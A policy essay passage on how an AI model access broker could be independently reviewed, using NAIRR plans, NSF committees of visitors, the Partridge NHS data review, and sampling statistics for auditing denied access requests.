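Independent reviewers need the broker's records. The task force wanted the evaluator to plan its work while the operator was still setting up, so that the operator's systems would collect the right data from the start. The records would cover declined and awarded proposals, and the publications and patents that came out of the research. With both sets of proposals, an evaluator could check whether declined applicants did good work elsewhere. At an access broker, the evaluator would also need withdrawn requests, the request reviewers' notes, recusals and any messages in which a developer refused.

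They also need something to measure. The task force set four goals for NAIRR: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. An appendix to the plan gives examples of possible measures, but the steering committee of agency officials would develop the actual ones with NAIRR's other governing bodies. The committee would also work with the evaluator on periodic reviews. An operator could make progress on all four goals and still treat some applicants unfairly, so an access broker should add a measure of fairness, such as the share of denials that an outside reader would have decided differently. It should also fix the interval between reviews, perhaps at two years, because a "periodic" review is easy to postpone.

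Someone has to publish the finished review. Under the task force's plan, the operator and the steering committee would each issue a public annual report, but the description of the evaluator does not mention publishing its findings. A broker's charter could require publication within 60 days, allow redactions only for security, and require the number of redactions to be disclosed.

The broker's board should reply in writing to each finding from a review, as a director would to a user committee's recommendations, and the funder should read the replies before it renews the grant.

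NAIRR has not adopted the task force's arrangement so far. NSF has left an outside evaluation optional, and the latest House version of the CREATE AI Act relies on the operator's own annual report.

### Committees of visitors and the Partridge review

NSF has long used a closer check on its own grant programs. Every few years it has invited a committee of visitors, made up of outside scientists, to review how a program handles proposals. The visitors read a sample of files, both funded and declined, including the reviews and the program officer's reasons. They consider whether the program chose suitable reviewers, dealt with conflicts of interest and explained its decisions. They write a report, which NSF publishes with a response from the program's managers.

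An access broker could copy most of NSF's visitor review. Reading declined files matters most, because rejected applicants have the least chance to be heard. But the visitors do not overturn individual decisions, so a rejected researcher would still need an appeal even if the visitors found the decision unconvincing. NSF also invites the visitors itself, and many of them work in fields that depend on its grants.

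One such review followed a scandal in England's health service. In early 2014, newspapers reported that hospital records had reached the insurance industry. The records came from the NHS Information Centre, which had closed the year before. Its successor, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, asked Sir Nick Partridge, one of its own nonexecutive directors, to review the old body's data releases. The accounting firm PwC did the detailed work, identifying about 3,000 releases between 2005 and 2013 and examining a sample closely.

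Partridge reported lapses in the controls in June 2014. In two cases, nobody could establish who had received the data. The successor body accepted his recommendations and began to audit organizations that held its data.

A broker that loses track of two copies of a frontier model's weights has a serious problem, even though two releases out of 3,000 is a small share. The finding also shows that record-keeping has to come first, because even a thorough reviewer cannot reconstruct a decision that nobody wrote down. Partridge examined the data the old body had released, but not the requests it had refused. His review therefore tested whether the body had been careful enough with data, but could not show whether it had been fair to researchers. A broker needs reviewers to check both how carefully it grants access and how fairly it treats researchers.

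### What 60 files can show

A broker that has operated for years may have too many files for anyone to read them all. Suppose it has denied 2,000 requests, and reviewers draw 60 of the denials at random, read each carefully and find no wrong decisions.

The true error rate could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high. If 5 percent of the denials were wrong, each file drawn would have a 95 percent chance of being sound, and the chance that all 60 were sound would be 0.95^60, or 4.6 percent. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 5 percent. Dividing three by the number of files gives nearly the same upper limit.

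The limit depends on how many files the reviewers read and how many wrong decisions they find:

| Denials read | Wrong decisions found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 60 | 2 | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Even if reviewers find no mistakes in a sample of 60 denials, the broker's error rate could still be just under 5 percent. If the broker had denied 2,000 people, it would have wrongly refused nearly 100 of them at that rate. A new broker with 48 denials a year doesn't need to sample, because reviewers can read every file.

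### What the sample misses

The broker may treat most applicants well and one group badly. If independent researchers account for a tenth of the denials, a sample of 60 will include about six of them. Even if all six decisions were sound, the error rate for that group could be as high as 39 percent. Reviewers who want to know how the broker treats independent researchers should draw a separate sample of 60 from that group's denials, or read all of them if there are fewer.

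The reviewers can also make mistakes. A refusal may look reasonable on paper because the person who wrote it left out an inconvenient fact. If reviewers recognize only half of the wrong decisions they read, finding no errors in a sample of 60 decisions shows only that the error rate is below about 10 percent.

A sample of denials also leaves out withdrawn requests and wrong approvals, which may be more dangerous. The broker has files on both, so reviewers can sample these too.

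An independent review that samples the broker's files can't cover people who never applied. Suppose 500 researchers want to inspect a model's internals, but 200 of them don't apply because they have heard that nobody without a university post gets access. If the broker decided the other 300 requests correctly, reviewers would find nothing wrong, however many files they sampled.

To find researchers who wanted access but never applied, reviewers have to look beyond the broker's records. They could take a random sample of people who have recently published or posted research on AI models, and ask whether they wanted access, whether they applied and, if not, why. If 100 people answer and 30 of them wanted access but did not apply, the reviewers can group those 30 by reason. Some will have found an open model that suited them better, which is not the broker's fault. Others may have given up because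 the form required an institutional email address, which the broker can fix quickly. People with a grievance are more likely to answer the survey, so the 30 percent figure would be rough, but the reasons would still be useful. The survey would also miss students who have not published anything yet, though reviewers might reach some of them through university departments.

### Cost, delay and friendly reviewers

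A small broker could probably afford both reviews and appeals. If two reviewers each spend two hours on each of 60 files, their 240 hours would cost $24,000 at $100 an hour. For a broker with a budget of $1 million a year, a review every two years would take 1.2 percent of its spending, about the same share as the task force planned for NAIRR. The survey and the written report would add to this. A dozen appeals a year, at ten hours each, would take 120 hours. A broker in its first year with ten requests may find all this harder to afford. It could begin with appeals and have one outsider read all ten files.

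Delay is a more serious objection. A review that comes out two years after a wrong refusal doesn't help a doctoral student who has since changed topics. Reviewers could instead read 15 files every quarter and publish the combined result once a year. When they find that an applicant was wrongly refused, the broker can contact the applicant while the project is still possible. Appeals can also cause delay if the same staff handle appeals and new requests, which is another reason to use an outside panel.

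Some developers will worry that a dangerous applicant could keep access by appealing. The broker can address this by setting different rules for different access levels. A researcher with ordinary API access could keep it during the appeal, under closer monitoring. Someone with access to a model's internals would lose it until the panel decides, so the panel should hear those cases first.

The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may be too friendly to the broker. The people best able to judge a refused request for fine-tuning are researchers who may want fine-tuning from the same broker next year. Partridge sat on the board of the body that commissioned his review, though criticism was easier because he was mostly examining the work of its predecessor. He still reported embarrassing findings, so an insider's review can be useful. A review by an insider that finds no problems is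 less reassuring, because readers cannot tell whether the reviewer overlooked or left out any.

A broker can reduce the problem by letting its funder choose one reviewer and its user committee another, and by barring both reviewers from applying for a year afterward. The reviewers should draw the sample themselves and receive their fee whatever they conclude.

The funder can also test the reviewers. Before the review, it could ask someone outside the broker to write ten realistic files that each contain a clearly wrong denial, and mix them in with the 60 real ones. If the reviewers catch nine of the ten, readers have good reason to trust a clean result on the rest. If they catch only three, the funder should hire different reviewers.
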